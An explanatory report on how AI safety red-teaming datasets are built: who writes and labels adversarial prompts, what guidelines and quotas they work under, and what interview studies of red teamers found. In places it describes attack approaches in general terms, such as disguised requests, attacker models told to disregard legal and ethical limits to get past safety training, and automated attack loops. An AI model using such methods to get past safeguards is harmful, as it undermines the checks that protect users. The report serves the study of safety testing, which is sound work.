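# Judgement calls by the people who write red-teaming prompts, and the limits of central rules for AI safety data

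## How a safety dataset is made and who writes its prompts

A safety dataset is a collection of adversarial prompts, often with responses and labels attached, that developers use to test or train an AI model for safety. An adversarial prompt is an input written to draw a harmful or forbidden response, such as a request for help with a fraud or a question that invites the model to insult a religious group. Red teaming is the wider activity of testing an AI system by trying to make it behave harmfully. Most of the systems tested are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

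Red teaming began as a military exercise in which one team played the enemy to find weaknesses in its own side's plans, and computer security later adopted it, as Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues recount in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026). CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, compares AI red teaming to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. The bank has to decide which kind of burglar to test against, because a climber needs rope and lockpicks, a smooth talker needs personnel files, and a team equipped for one job will learn little about the other. AI testers make the equivalent decision in a threat model, which describes the system, who might misuse it and what would count as harm.

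The usual result of such a test is an attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a response judged harmful. If 50 prompts in 1,000 do so, the rate is 5%. Replacing half the prompts with milder ones, or using a stricter judge, changes the rate even though the model is the same.

Most safety datasets that outsiders can inspect are used for testing models. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that 170 are for evaluation only. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets and found 112 for evaluation and six that consist of good example conversations made for training. Companies also hold data that neither count covers. For example, OpenAI mentions in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that it runs tests on difficult requests taken from real use and from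 human red teaming.

In *SURE*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2026) at Korea Telecom describe how they used safety data for training. They had a model write at least two responses to each adversarial prompt, and crowd workers scored each response for safety from 0 to 4. The highest-scoring response became an example for the model to imitate, and pairs with unequal scores taught it to prefer the better one. Developers train separate filters in a similar way. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic, the company behind Claude, revised its written rules for biology questions with advice from experts, developed new training data from those rules and retrained its filter to block fewer harmless requests.

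A gap in a test set leaves a weakness unmeasured, while a bad label in a training set can affect how the model treats the public. Such a label can make the model too lax or too cautious, and Han and colleagues warn that too much weight on safety makes a service look incompetent and overly strict.

### From a rule about drugs to a finished dataset

A rule such as "do not help with illegal drug use" fits on one line, but the dataset may need thousands of prompts, and several people have to make decisions in turning the rule into those prompts. The public record of these decisions is unusually full for AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry nonprofit MLCommons. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes most of them.

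Making a safety dataset starts with a policy, which at a company is usually the document that lists what customers may not do with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, reports tests on requests that touch on areas of its Usage Policy. What counts as illegal depends on the country. One researcher whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed struggled to judge whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law at home differed from the law where he worked. MLCommons chose to treat all locales alike, and its definition covers "unlawfully creating or using regulated substances" without specifying a jurisdiction. The Korea Telecom team consulted Korean legal and government sources and accepts that some of its categories suit Korean values in particular. A global rule makes scores comparable, but it leaves whoever writes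 or labels a cannabis prompt to decide whether the activity is illegal.

The next step is a harm taxonomy, the list of categories of harm that the dataset should cover. AILuminate has twelve categories and none for drugs. It lists drug crimes as one of six examples under "nonviolent crimes", alongside fraud, theft and hacking. By contrast, Anthropic added "illegal and controlled substances" as a separate category in its standard safety tests for its model Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 8*, a third party's summary of that model's documentation. The Korean taxonomy divides harmful content into 41 subcategories, but no heading mentions illegal drugs. Workers presumably choose whether to put a drug prompt under "illegal acts", "violations of laws" or "violations of public morals". Separate categories matter because each gets its own score. A model that handles theft and fraud well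 can do badly on drugs and still get a respectable score for nonviolent crimes.

A guideline then turns the category into written instructions for what a prompt writer should produce and how an annotator, the person who labels or ranks prompts and responses, should judge it. Whoever writes the guideline has to say what "help" means. Under AILuminate's definitions, a response may describe drug crimes but may not enable, encourage or endorse them. A warning that two drugs are dangerous together may keep a user alive, but it also makes the drug-taking easier. Under the guidance, common knowledge is allowed unless the user shows malicious intent, annotators should assume benign intent when a case is truly ambiguous, and a character in a story may say what the chatbot itself should not. The annotator still has to decide whether the warning counts as common knowledge.

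The guideline also settles how explicit or disguised the prompts should be. For AILuminate, MLCommons hired three suppliers to produce prompts. One of them, the data company Toloka, wrote its own guidelines from MLCommons' requirements and had experts write 200 example prompts, according to Toloka's *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons*. Ghosh and colleagues describe two imaginary users, both malicious or vulnerable. One is naive and asks outright, and the other is knowledgeable and supplies a misleading context. Toloka also describes a third, an ordinary user with safe intentions, so prompts for a rule about drugs could come from an anxious parent or a nurse as well as a buyer.

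Quotas determine how many prompts a dataset has on each topic. AILuminate has a practice set and an official grading set, each with 1,000 prompts per category. An even six-way split of the nonviolent crimes category would give about 167 drug prompts per set. But the published criteria for suppliers require an even spread only across categories and imaginary users, so a supplier could deliver 20 drug prompts or 400. Toloka divided the categories further, into 375 subcategories of its own. Equal quotas are also a judgement, since they give defamation as many prompts as weapons of mass destruction. Han and colleagues ranked their subcategories by real-world risk and use, and produced prompts for the high-ranking ones first.

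A prompt writer's instructions might specify only nonviolent crime, drugs and a knowledgeable user. The writer then chooses the drug, which could be cannabis, heroin or somebody else's prescription tablets. The user could be buying it, growing it, taking it or hiding it from an employer, and could ask bluntly or pretend to be writing a school essay. The writer also picks a country, perhaps without noticing, by using a slang word or a currency.

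Reviewers then keep, change or drop what the writers produce. Toloka's experts accepted good prompts and improved or rejected weak ones. Korea Telecom used software to delete prompts that closely resembled others. MLCommons ran further checks, including one in which fifteen volunteers each read 30 to 50 prompts for realism. That check covered at most 750 prompts across four languages. Reviewing can continue after release. One researcher in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, because their labels did not match his understanding of copyright violation.

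Annotators complete the dataset by labelling the responses. Suppose a model answers a drug question with neutral, widely known facts and does not refuse. Under AILuminate's guideline, that response is acceptable as long as the user has shown no malicious intent. Under Korea Telecom's, it scores 0, which means unsafe, because a response earns points for refusing and for giving a reason for the refusal, and general information adds to the score only when both are present. Two sets of annotators can therefore follow their guidelines correctly and give the same response opposite labels.

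### Writing, including and labelling

Making a safety dataset involves three kinds of choice. The first is what to write, such as which drug a prompt asks about, who the speaker is and how the request is disguised. The second is what to include, which people decide by setting quotas, deleting duplicates or rejecting drafts. The third is how to label each prompt by category and each response as safe or unsafe. Different people with different employers may make these choices. For the datasets in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), annotators from the company Alice.io wrote the prompts under that company's guidelines, and a separate group of contractors labelled the prompts and the models' responses.

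Labelling leaves the best evidence, because two people can label the same responses and a researcher can count how often they disagree. A rejected prompt may survive in a log, if the supplier keeps one. Choices about what to write are the hardest to study from the finished dataset, because there is no record of the prompts nobody thought of. Those omissions also carry over when later datasets reuse earlier entries. Of the 59 open datasets from 2024 in the review by Röttger and colleagues, 34 took some or all of their entries from older datasets.

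### The people who do the work

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025), by Zhang, Suh and colleagues, divides the people who do red teaming into four groups: hired experts, outsourced contractors, paid crowd workers and unpaid volunteers. Hired experts, such as security analysts or medical professionals, often have a job or contract with the organisation running the test, which wants their specialist knowledge. Outsourced contractors work through an intermediary firm for an hourly or per-task rate, typically under structured guidelines. Crowd workers take single paid tasks on platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They often start with less expertise but can build it up. Volunteers, like many who joined the public red-teaming challenge at the DEF CON security conference in 2023, take part out of interest or to learn. Their expertise varies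 widely, and their tie to the organiser is informal.

Researchers call people paid to write or label data, usually through a contractor or platform, "data workers." The term "task designer" fits the person who sets up their work and writes the instructions. Anthropic still uses workers from data work platforms for adversarial testing and safety evaluation.

In real projects, the groups overlap. Korea Telecom's "crowdworkers" came through a data company, which paid them at its own rates and did not have to tell the researchers who they were. Han and colleagues reasoned that detailed guidelines would stop the workers' demographics from affecting the data. That is a large assumption, and nobody can check it without information about the workers.

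"Expert" can also mean different things. The safety training data for *LLM360 K2* (2025), an open-source language model, began with about 1,200 prompts by six "expert annotators" who held bachelor's degrees. The prompts had to cover more than 120 categories, so each category had ten or fewer on average, though a later collaboration added 50,000 prompts. Sometimes the relevant expertise is knowledge of a place. MLCommons brought in Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to produce 2,000 Hindi prompts on hate and sex-related crimes with the help of social workers, journalists and psychologists. According to its *Robust Assessment Standard*, MLCommons's main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking Indian culture.

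Academic authors fit awkwardly into this scheme. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 144 open datasets and found that people had written about half of them by hand. In most of those cases, the same people wrote the accompanying paper. Such an author designs the task, writes the prompts and often reviews them, and any guidelines that fail to cover a case are their own.

Language models now do much of the writing too. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and classed 190 as automated and 38 as manual. They counted published work, so these figures don't directly measure how many prompts models write. In one common arrangement, a person writes an instruction, a model generates attacks from it and revises those that fail, and a second model scores the results. Toloka mixed the two approaches by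 giving a model its experts' 200 prompts as examples and having people check the output. Scoring has also become more automated. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found that more than half of the tools that run tests had AI scorers, while none had built-in support for human scoring. People still choose the instruction and the examples, so automation moves some of their choices to an earlier step.

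### Who decides when the guidance runs out

Discretion is the room for choice that rules and guidelines leave, and a judgement call is one use of it. Centralised governance is control of a dataset's content through rules that a company, standards body or state sets for the people who produce it. AILuminate has both, since MLCommons set the twelve categories and the size of each, while the suppliers decided how many of the prompts would concern drugs.

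Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, citing earlier research, describe data workers who must make judgement calls about red-teaming prompts without clear guidance or support, and they read this as "revealing the limits of centralized governance". That inference needs care because guidance can be missing for two reasons. Either nobody wrote it, in which case the centre could write more, or no rule could have foreseen the case. The drug rule has gaps of both kinds. One sentence naming a jurisdiction would settle a good many of the cannabis prompts, but it is much harder to imagine a sentence that would settle every prompt involving a warning, a short story or a worried parent. This leaves open who decides what the dataset contains when guidance runs out, and how many of those decisions better rules could settle.

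## What interviews with red teamers and dataset makers show

The claim that data workers make judgement calls without clear guidance or support comes from one sentence in the literature review of a paper that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues presented in April 2026 at CHI, the leading academic conference on human-computer interaction. For this point they cite an essay in which Zhang and colleagues divide red teamers into experts, contractors, crowd workers and volunteers. The essay is about automation and includes no interviews with prompt writers or surveys of them. Its evidence about workers comes from research on online content moderators.

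### The essay behind the claim

Zhang and colleagues' four-page essay in the June 2025 issue of the magazine *interactions* responds to growing enthusiasm for having AI models do the red teaming. Enthusiasts argue that automation is cheaper and faster than people, spares people from distressing material, and lets one method cover many AI systems. Zhang and colleagues accept these benefits, but for each one they name something they fear developers will lose.

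Zhang and colleagues contrast speed with proficiency, the skill that red teamers build up over time. They draw a warning from content moderation, where people decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Platforms automated part of that work to save money, and moderators then had to work faster without more support. Many left, and some sued. Zhang and colleagues would prefer software that helps red teamers learn, such as training material that gradually becomes more disturbing, or a tool that produces variations on an expert's prompt.

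Zhang and colleagues answer the argument about distress by appealing to agency, the power to make meaningful decisions about the work. Keeping people away from harmful material protects them, but it also keeps them from overseeing the test. Automated moderation can flag harmless posts about LGBTQ+ subjects, for example, and moderators then have to spend time clearing them. Zhang and colleagues would let software handle the obvious violations and leave the subtle ones to people.

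They argue that red teaming at scale should be adaptable. Automated moderation has removed pictures of women breastfeeding, which the rules allowed, and Facebook failed to detect hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. Standard attack prompts could miss local context in the same way, so the essay proposes combining automated testing with people who examine particular systems case by case.

Zhang and colleagues use the phrase "judgment calls" once, in their discussion of agency, to describe something that content moderators are good at and that automation should leave room for. The sentence by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues instead presents judgment calls as a hardship for prompt writers who lack guidance. Zhang and colleagues describe contractors as typically working under structured guidelines, and the closest they come to saying that guidance is missing is a remark that red teaming has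 no standard definition of success. They don't mention centralised governance by name, although their argument about adaptability is related to it, because a method designed centrally for every system will fit some places badly.

Evidence about moderators applies reasonably well to labelling, because moderators and annotators both apply a written rule to material that someone else, or a machine, has produced. It is weak evidence about how prompt writers choose what to write, because they have to invent the material.

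Just before the claim, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a second paper, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024). In it, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues suggest that red teamers employed by AI companies may have little training in languages, culture, history, law or ethics, because their employers do not ask for it or reward it. That would be a lack of support, but the wording is cautious and covers only employees. Two of the paper's four writers, Mary Gray and Jina Suh, also worked on the essay about automation, so the two citations are less independent than they look.

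The claim may still be true, but it needs better evidence than the cited source provides. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' own interviews are the natural place to look for it first.

### What 22 dataset makers decided

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched Hugging Face and Papers with Code, two websites where AI researchers share their work, for people who had released red-teaming datasets or done research with them. They listed 107 candidates, ranked them by downloads, citations and similar signs of popularity, and invited the top 76. Twenty-two accepted, of whom twelve had created a dataset and ten had reused one. All 22 had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD students, and one was in high school. Three of the 16 people invited from industry accepted.

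These participants differ greatly from the data workers in the claim. A PhD student building a dataset for a paper has no client to satisfy and can settle a doubtful case alone.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers read the person's papers beforehand and asked about specific decisions, which makes it harder for interviewees to give a tidied-up account.

One PhD student had filled most of a dataset with requests for illegal advice and included only some questions about fake news on celebrities. The student considered illegal acts "most important and most straightforward". People can dispute how important a harm is, while how straightforward it is has more to do with the dataset maker's convenience, because it is easier to tell whether a model has helped with a burglary than whether a false story about an actor did any damage. If many dataset makers think this way, models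 will face more tests on crimes than on rumours, regardless of which does more harm.

Another researcher's team built a dataset about social stigmas by asking people about them and reading the literature, then keeping only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. This may have removed some implausible suggestions, but it could equally have removed stigmas that are real elsewhere and unfamiliar to Americans. Nobody can tell from the finished dataset which happened.

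Several participants were unsure about legal questions. Besides the researcher who could not decide about cannabis, two others wondered whether a chatbot infringes copyright by supplying the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song. One of those two was the researcher who removed the copyright prompts from HarmBench. A copyright lawyer could have helped him, but none of the 22 participants had worked with anyone outside computer science on red teaming. A few had done so on other projects, including one who worked with biologists on drug discovery. One participant thought only a professional could judge whether a model's answer about poison gas was accurate.

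Judging the responses was no easier than choosing the prompts. A model might answer a request for bomb-making instructions with a made-up method that could not hurt anyone. The scorer can count this as a failure because the model complied, or can count only instructions that would work. Counting every compliant answer gives a higher attack success rate. Other responses began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful information.

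Participants took many of their decisions about what counts as harmful from existing datasets or software. Those who reused AdvBench, a popular benchmark for attacks on models, or BeaverTails, which sorts malicious questions into 14 categories, also adopted its definitions of harm. One researcher used OpenAI's moderation tool to pick out adversarial prompts from existing conversations, then kept only those whose responses a second tool, Llama Guard, classed as harmful. Such a dataset leaves out anything that either tool misses, including kinds of harm that the tools' designers never considered.

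Participants reused data mostly for practical reasons. Two took what was available at the time. Another chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which made his results comparable with theirs. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that participants rarely questioned the categories after adopting them, but they complained about repetition, which audits of reused datasets can measure. One said that BeaverTails contains more than 100 harmful actions but that most are rewordings of one another.

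Starting afresh has its own drawbacks. A researcher who tested models in Spanish and Basque fixed 22 categories before testing began. An engineer in South Korea instead read about what users had tried on a chatbot and sorted it into six types of risk. Sorting afterwards can catch unexpected harms that a fixed list might miss, but the result depends more on who does the sorting.

Twenty of the 22 participants thought of red teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts for the ones that work. On that view, a good dataset has a wide range of prompts that often succeed, and there is little reason to consider who might be harmed. Participants tended to assess risks for people in general rather than for specific groups, such as teenagers or the elderly. One participant, who had trained in machine learning, disliked rewriting prompts because he felt it contributed little to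 the technology. People in a field that values prompt writing so little may not put much effort into guidance for it.

Central rules directly affected one participant. OpenAI cut off his laboratory's access to its models because the red-teaming study involved generating harmful content, which broke the terms of use.

### Red teamers who answer to a manager

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, including some who worked under instruction. Ten worked at technology companies, including two outsourced red teamers who tested other firms' systems, and five were university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience.

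The paper's abstract and participant table give a total of 17 people, but several breakdowns add up to 15, perhaps because Ren and colleagues used the first two interviews to refine their questions and then left them out of some tallies. For instance, they report that 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them. Such figures describe a small group of uncertain size and can't be taken as rates for the industry.

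One interviewee, an outside expert on risk management, tested a chatbot that a government body had developed. His team received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of the terms. At a large social media company, a team of four similarly divided up a keyword list. Their meetings dealt with each person's keywords, and they had no wider goal to discuss.

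This is an unusually pure form of centralised governance. Somebody above the prompt writers has decided exactly which words count as harmful, and a computer could check the results. But the risk expert's team still had to think of questions that might elicit a listed term. Their manager told them to use their imagination and avoid any technique already described online, since the engineers would have fixed it.

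Sensitive words were also a poor target for many purposes, because a chatbot can mislead or endanger a person without using one and can use one in a sensible warning. Ren and colleagues worry that this kind of testing leads companies to deal with the harms that regulators recognise and leave others unexamined. An engineer at an e-commerce company said that violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single her company out, so it aimed to be the second least compliant.

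Both outsourced red teamers described pressure to let the blue team (the people defending the system) win. One said his boss was already hinting at this by the fifth day of a test, to avoid trouble later. The other had tested a weather-prediction system. His team generated false reports of weather disasters with some entertaining touches, and the managers at first saw them as material for promoting the product on social media. Later the managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. The tests had exposed a flaw in the system's basic design that the defenders could not repair.

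Both men received clear signals about which results would be welcome, so they did not lack guidance, but those signals worked against the purpose of testing. A prompt writer in their position might choose milder prompts, though neither man described doing so. They were also outnumbered. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and a red team elsewhere consisted of four part-time interns. Testing also tended to come after developers had built the system, when any serious finding meant expensive changes.

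Ren and colleagues asked red teamers whom the testing should protect, and judged the answers vague and inconsistent. One named people who readily believe others, one named teenagers whose mental state might suffer, and one named only the customers of her company's shopping platform. That judgement seems a little harsh, because the red teamers worked on different products, and customers are the obvious people to protect on a shopping platform. The stronger criticism is that few red teamers had drawn on any research into users. Some tried to imagine the user's point of view, which makes the choice of victim and situation depend on what the tester happens to know.

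Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support to people who handled disturbing material. One of the outsourced red teamers said his company might give some guidance in meetings, but "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Some colleagues comforted one another, and others endured the material. The e-commerce engineer said managers had gradually moved testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. A senior male colleague, who had since resigned, had told her that the material affected his sex life, and a manager considered the work bad for men's health. Managers also thought women were less likely to quit.

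"Support" in the original claim could mean different things. The academic dataset makers had no experts to consult about law or chemistry. The Chinese red teamers often had nobody to help them after upsetting work, and the two outsourced workers among them had managers who did not want to hear about serious flaws. A longer guideline would not have solved any of these problems.

### Instructions left open on purpose

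Some organisers of red teaming prefer to give little guidance. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) studied events that invite experts or members of the public to test a model, and practice inside companies. The researchers, from the New York research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, interviewed 26 people between August 2023 and May 2024. They found interviewees through their own networks and introductions. They also observed three events: the DEF CON challenge, one where election officials and other experts checked models' answers about elections, and one in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that combined red teaming with trying out uses of AI in Black people's daily lives.

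One interviewee, an industry safety specialist, defined a model failure as a case where a human would say "this shouldn't have happened". Her definition depends on a person's judgement, so a rule can inform that judgement but cannot replace it. She added that "we cannot really define for other people what is safe".

Her point applies much more to some harms than to others. Singh and colleagues note that people generally agree on whether a model has leaked private information, but can argue endlessly about whether it represents opposing viewpoints fairly. A central rule can settle most privacy cases, but a rule on fairness will often just record its writer's opinion. Such a rule may still be useful if the aim is consistent labels.

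Singh and colleagues say that organisers have to choose how specific their instructions should be. An organiser can tell red teamers exactly which failures to look for or ask them to use their own judgement. Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find harmless-looking prompts that lead image generators to produce unsafe pictures, set out four very broad categories, such as violent imagery and stereotypes, and let participants explore within them. The organisers wanted failures that nobody had thought to list, and detailed guidelines could have steered people away from those.

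Organisers thus sometimes leave guidance out on purpose. Whether that is fair to the people who must then use their own judgement depends on the job. A volunteer who misjudges what the organisers want loses an afternoon, but a crowd worker may have the work rejected and go unpaid.

Interviewees were also uneasy about whom a red teamer should pretend to be. One said his team behaved like adversaries, not normal users. Another disliked the term "red-teaming" for tests of content safety because it cast his company's users as the enemy. The role affects what a score can mean because, as Singh and colleagues point out, prompts from people trying to break a model do not show how often it fails people using it normally.

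### The missing interviews with contracted prompt writers

These interviews include hardly any of the data workers in the original claim, who are paid to write prompts under somebody else's instructions. Singh and colleagues did interview three contracted red teamers, who were an artist and design researcher, an expert on human rights assessments, and an academic who had helped to design a public event. Companies hire such people for their judgement, and people hired that way are presumably freer to question a brief than someone paid by the task.

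The two outsourced red teamers in China are closer to this report's subject, although one described the job largely as simulated hacking. He also said his company recruits especially aggressive users, trains them and places them among its professional red teamers. Those users would be worth interviewing, because they seem to have been picked for a skill that no guideline describes.

*Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025) does include crowd workers. It covers annotation and content moderation as well as red teaming. Its first author, Alice Qian, also led the essay on automation, where she is listed as Alice Qian Zhang. The researchers held design sessions of about an hour with 11 crowd workers, 15 task designers and three representatives of crowdsourcing platforms. Workers described a real task, imagined an ideal warning about harmful content, and then commented on mock-ups.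 Some mock-ups gave workers no way to opt out, and others let them filter out particular subjects, such as cyberbullying.

Workers wanted clear, specific warnings. Some task designers feared that too much detail would put people off, and the platforms wanted to protect workers without intervening much. Both of the study's research questions concern warnings, so the "discretion" in its title mainly refers to whether a worker accepts a task, rather than what the worker writes after accepting it.

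No published study seems to have asked a sizeable group of contracted prompt writers how they decide what to write. One obvious reason is that researchers have little access to them. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues explain that companies often keep red teaming confidential and that academics usually do so until publication, so there are few opportunities to watch people at work. Outsourced workers are even harder to reach because a company may not know who they are, as with Korea Telecom's crowd workers. Workers may also be afraid to speak openly. Qian and colleagues met workers separately from task designers so that the workers could talk more freely about the people who set their tasks.

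### How often such calls occur and what they change

Interviews are a good way to learn people's reasons. The researcher who removed 100 prompts from HarmBench could explain that he disagreed with the labels, which nobody could have learned by comparing the old and new files. But interviews with 22 people who each recall a few decisions cannot establish how common such decisions are, for example whether a contracted prompt writer meets a doubtful case every ten minutes or once a week. The invitations also went first to the makers of the most popular datasets, whose habits may be unusual.

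The effect of a decision is equally hard to determine from an interview. Suppose a dataset has 400 prompts, and one person's view of copyright leads them to remove the 100 prompts about it. If a model gives a harmful response to 60 of the copyright prompts and 30 of the other 300, the removal lowers its attack success rate from 22.5% (90 in 400) to 10% (30 in 300). If the model instead fails on only 10 of the copyright prompts, the rate is 10% with or without them. A researcher needs the model's responses to the removed prompts to know which case applies.

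People also cannot report choices that they did not notice making. A prompt writer who always imagines a young man asking about drugs may not remember choosing to. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that observation could uncover more of this unspoken side of the work. Another way is to give several people the same instruction and compare what they write.

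## What written instructions tell prompt writers

Instructions for human red teamers usually name a kind of harm and leave the person to work out how to produce it. The best evidence is the review by Feffer and colleagues, which covers instructions for models as well as for the people in its 38 manual exercises.

Three of the researchers read overlapping parts of the material, noted how the sets of instructions differed, and merged their notes into thirteen dimensions. They discussed their disagreements but did not measure them, and they worked only from public reports. The review therefore shows the range of instructions in use better than it shows how common each kind is.

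### From an open request to a list of criteria

Nine of the thirteen dimensions cover matters such as length, pay, time limits and the format of reports. The other four relate more directly to what prompt writers can decide for themselves.

Some organisers ask for any harmful behaviour, and others name a single area such as medicine or cybersecurity. Some give no definition of harm, some give one line, and some list several categories with criteria for each. Without a definition, a prompt writer has to guess which responses the organiser will count as harmful.

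Some instructions give no examples, some suggest topics, and others include complete attacks to imitate. Limits on activity also vary, and tend to be stricter for people than for models. Organisers may forbid people to damage a system or to mix several topics in one conversation, but they often tell models to disregard legal and ethical limits. Feffer and colleagues think this may be necessary to get past the models' own safety training.

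The appendix sorts 26 of the manual exercises by target. Of these, 21 named specific categories of harm and five left the target open. It also sorts 20 exercises by whether the organisers restricted the methods people could use, and in 16 they did not. Both counts are rough, and the second is shaky because it includes Meta's exercise among the unrestricted ones, although Meta limited messages to 30 words and told people to avoid swearing. Even so, most organisers seem to have decided what people should look for and let them choose the method.

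Feffer and colleagues later used five real sets of instructions in simulations, and chose them to be as different as possible.

| Organisation | Words | What to look for | Definition of harm | Examples | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2022) | 169 | Any bad behaviour in conversation | None | Four suggested topics | One topic per conversation |
| Meta (2021) | 138 | Offensive language | Three short definitions | None | No clearly offensive wording, 30 words per message |
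| KAIST, a Korean university (2026) | 73 | Stereotypes about universities outside the Seoul area | None | None, but cards with strategy hints | None |
| Gray Swan, a security company (2026) | 159 | Weaknesses in computer systems | None | None | No destructive actions |
| UK AI Security Institute (2025) | 373 | Failures of AI agents | Defined categories of behaviour | Some | Specific rules of engagement |

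Anthropic asked people to "make the AI behave badly", offered a few topics and added "please make up your own!" Someone following those instructions could write only about drugs or never mention them. Meta was much more precise, with short definitions of hate speech, personal attacks and profanity. But it also asked people to mark whether each reply would be acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. The answer depends on the worker's own sense of manners, which varies with age and country.

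KAIST gave the shortest instructions, to participants who had experienced the kind of stereotypes they were looking for. The organisers presumably expected them to recognise a harmful answer without a definition. Gray Swan also relied on what its testers already knew. They were cybersecurity professionals attacking computer systems, so they were not prompt writers in the usual sense. They received $2,000 for ten hours and were advised to "use your best judgement" about what was worth their time. If an action seemed likely to do more harm than good, they had to stop and ask a contact at the university for permission, which gave them a form of support that a longer document can't replace.

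Feffer and colleagues describe instructions for people as generally long, but the longest of these five would fit on one page. None is detailed enough to settle the earlier questions about a rule on drugs, such as whether a worried parent counts as an adversary. Some organisers gave more guidance elsewhere, such as Anthropic's separate tips on reviewing responses.

The review contains little about the data workers this inquiry began with. Its appendix lists nine manual exercises with subject experts and only two with crowd workers, or three counting Meta's, which another table describes as crowd work. When contractors write prompts for a vendor under a confidentiality agreement, there would rarely be public instructions to review.

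### What organisers and developers disclose

Some organisers publish their instructions in full, some withhold them for fear of misuse, and some mention that red teaming took place without describing the instructions. Feffer and colleagues don't count how many fall into each group, so their review doesn't show what share of exercises keep instructions private. Published instructions may also be incomplete, because people at an in-person event can ask the organisers to clarify them.

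Feffer and colleagues argue that readers can't interpret an attack success rate without knowing what instructions the prompt writers received. When the full instructions would be dangerous to release, they want organisers to describe them along the thirteen dimensions. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a company could reveal, without helping attackers, that its prompt writers had a definition of harm but no examples.

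Large AI developers used to disclose more than they do now. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) looked for answers to ten questions in the public documents on six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The questions covered who chose the aims of training, how the developer hired and prepared annotators, and where the prompts came from. Chalkidis found detailed answers for only three of the families, mostly in documents from 2022 and 2023.

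OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was the only one to share the actual guidelines. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, partly through Scale AI, a large supplier of data workers. It screened candidates by checking whether they agreed with its researchers about which material was sensitive and which responses were better. Such screening gives researchers control over a dataset beyond the written guidelines, because people who share their views will tend to settle unforeseen cases as they would.

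The guidelines also changed with the task. Annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but they put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An annotator following the guidelines could therefore prefer a frank answer about drugs in one task and a refusal in the other.

In 2022, by contrast, Anthropic's researchers wrote of helpfulness and harmlessness that they mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They did not remove workers who disagreed with the majority, and they hoped for varied data as a result. For the harm data, crowd workers tried to draw harmful replies from a model and picked the more harmful of two. Anthropic published excerpts and screenshots of its instructions. Because the company chose not to define the concepts, the lack of a definition is poor evidence that it was unable to write one.

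For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta had annotators write a prompt and then choose between two responses. It collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons, with separate guidelines for safety and helpfulness. In the safety guidelines, Meta told annotators to concentrate on adversarial prompts. The annotators decided what most of these prompts were about, unless the unpublished guidelines also set the topics.

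Later documents contain much less. Google reported that it chose prompts for Gemini 1.5 to cover its safety policies and likely uses, but gave no further detail. For Gemma, Chalkidis found nothing on how the company hired annotators or selected prompts. Meta's document for Llama 4 mentions combining human data from vendors with model-generated data, but does not name the vendors or describe their instructions.

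Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline, including commercial secrecy, a shift of attention to reasoning and other new abilities, and a lack of anything new to report. Developers also train on more model-written data, so there may be less human work to describe. But the work has not gone away, since Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 still list adversarial testing among the jobs of data workers.

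The survey concludes that annotators keep "substantial discretion" after their training and screening. Chalkidis infers this from what companies wrote, not from observing annotators at work. Companies may also have very detailed rules that they did not publish.

The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a nonprofit that sets out good practice in software security, divides a test into eight phases, from planning to fixing what the testers found. These phases help a manager organise the test more than they help a prompt writer decide what to write.

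Scale AI's *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) addresses the prompt writer's problem more directly. It recommends agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts. This is difficult in computer security because the same program can protect a network or break into it, and most people who ask for help with such a program are defenders. The paper also recommends scoring the user's request separately from the model's response. The request score shows whether a writer asked for something plainly criminal or something doubtful, a difference that a single pass or fail would hide. The advice is for organisations that run tests, so it does not establish what instructions Scale's own contractors receive.

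### Leaked rules for judging responses

Some of the private rulebooks have become public by accident. The best documented comes from Surge AI, whose clients include Google and OpenAI and which hires contractors through a subsidiary called DataAnnotation.Tech. According to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025), the company left an 83-page file, "Updated Safety Guidance", open to anyone with the link. The file covers medical advice, sexual content, violence, hate speech and more. It is many times longer than any of the five sets of instructions above, but its rules are for judging what a chatbot may answer, not for writing prompts.

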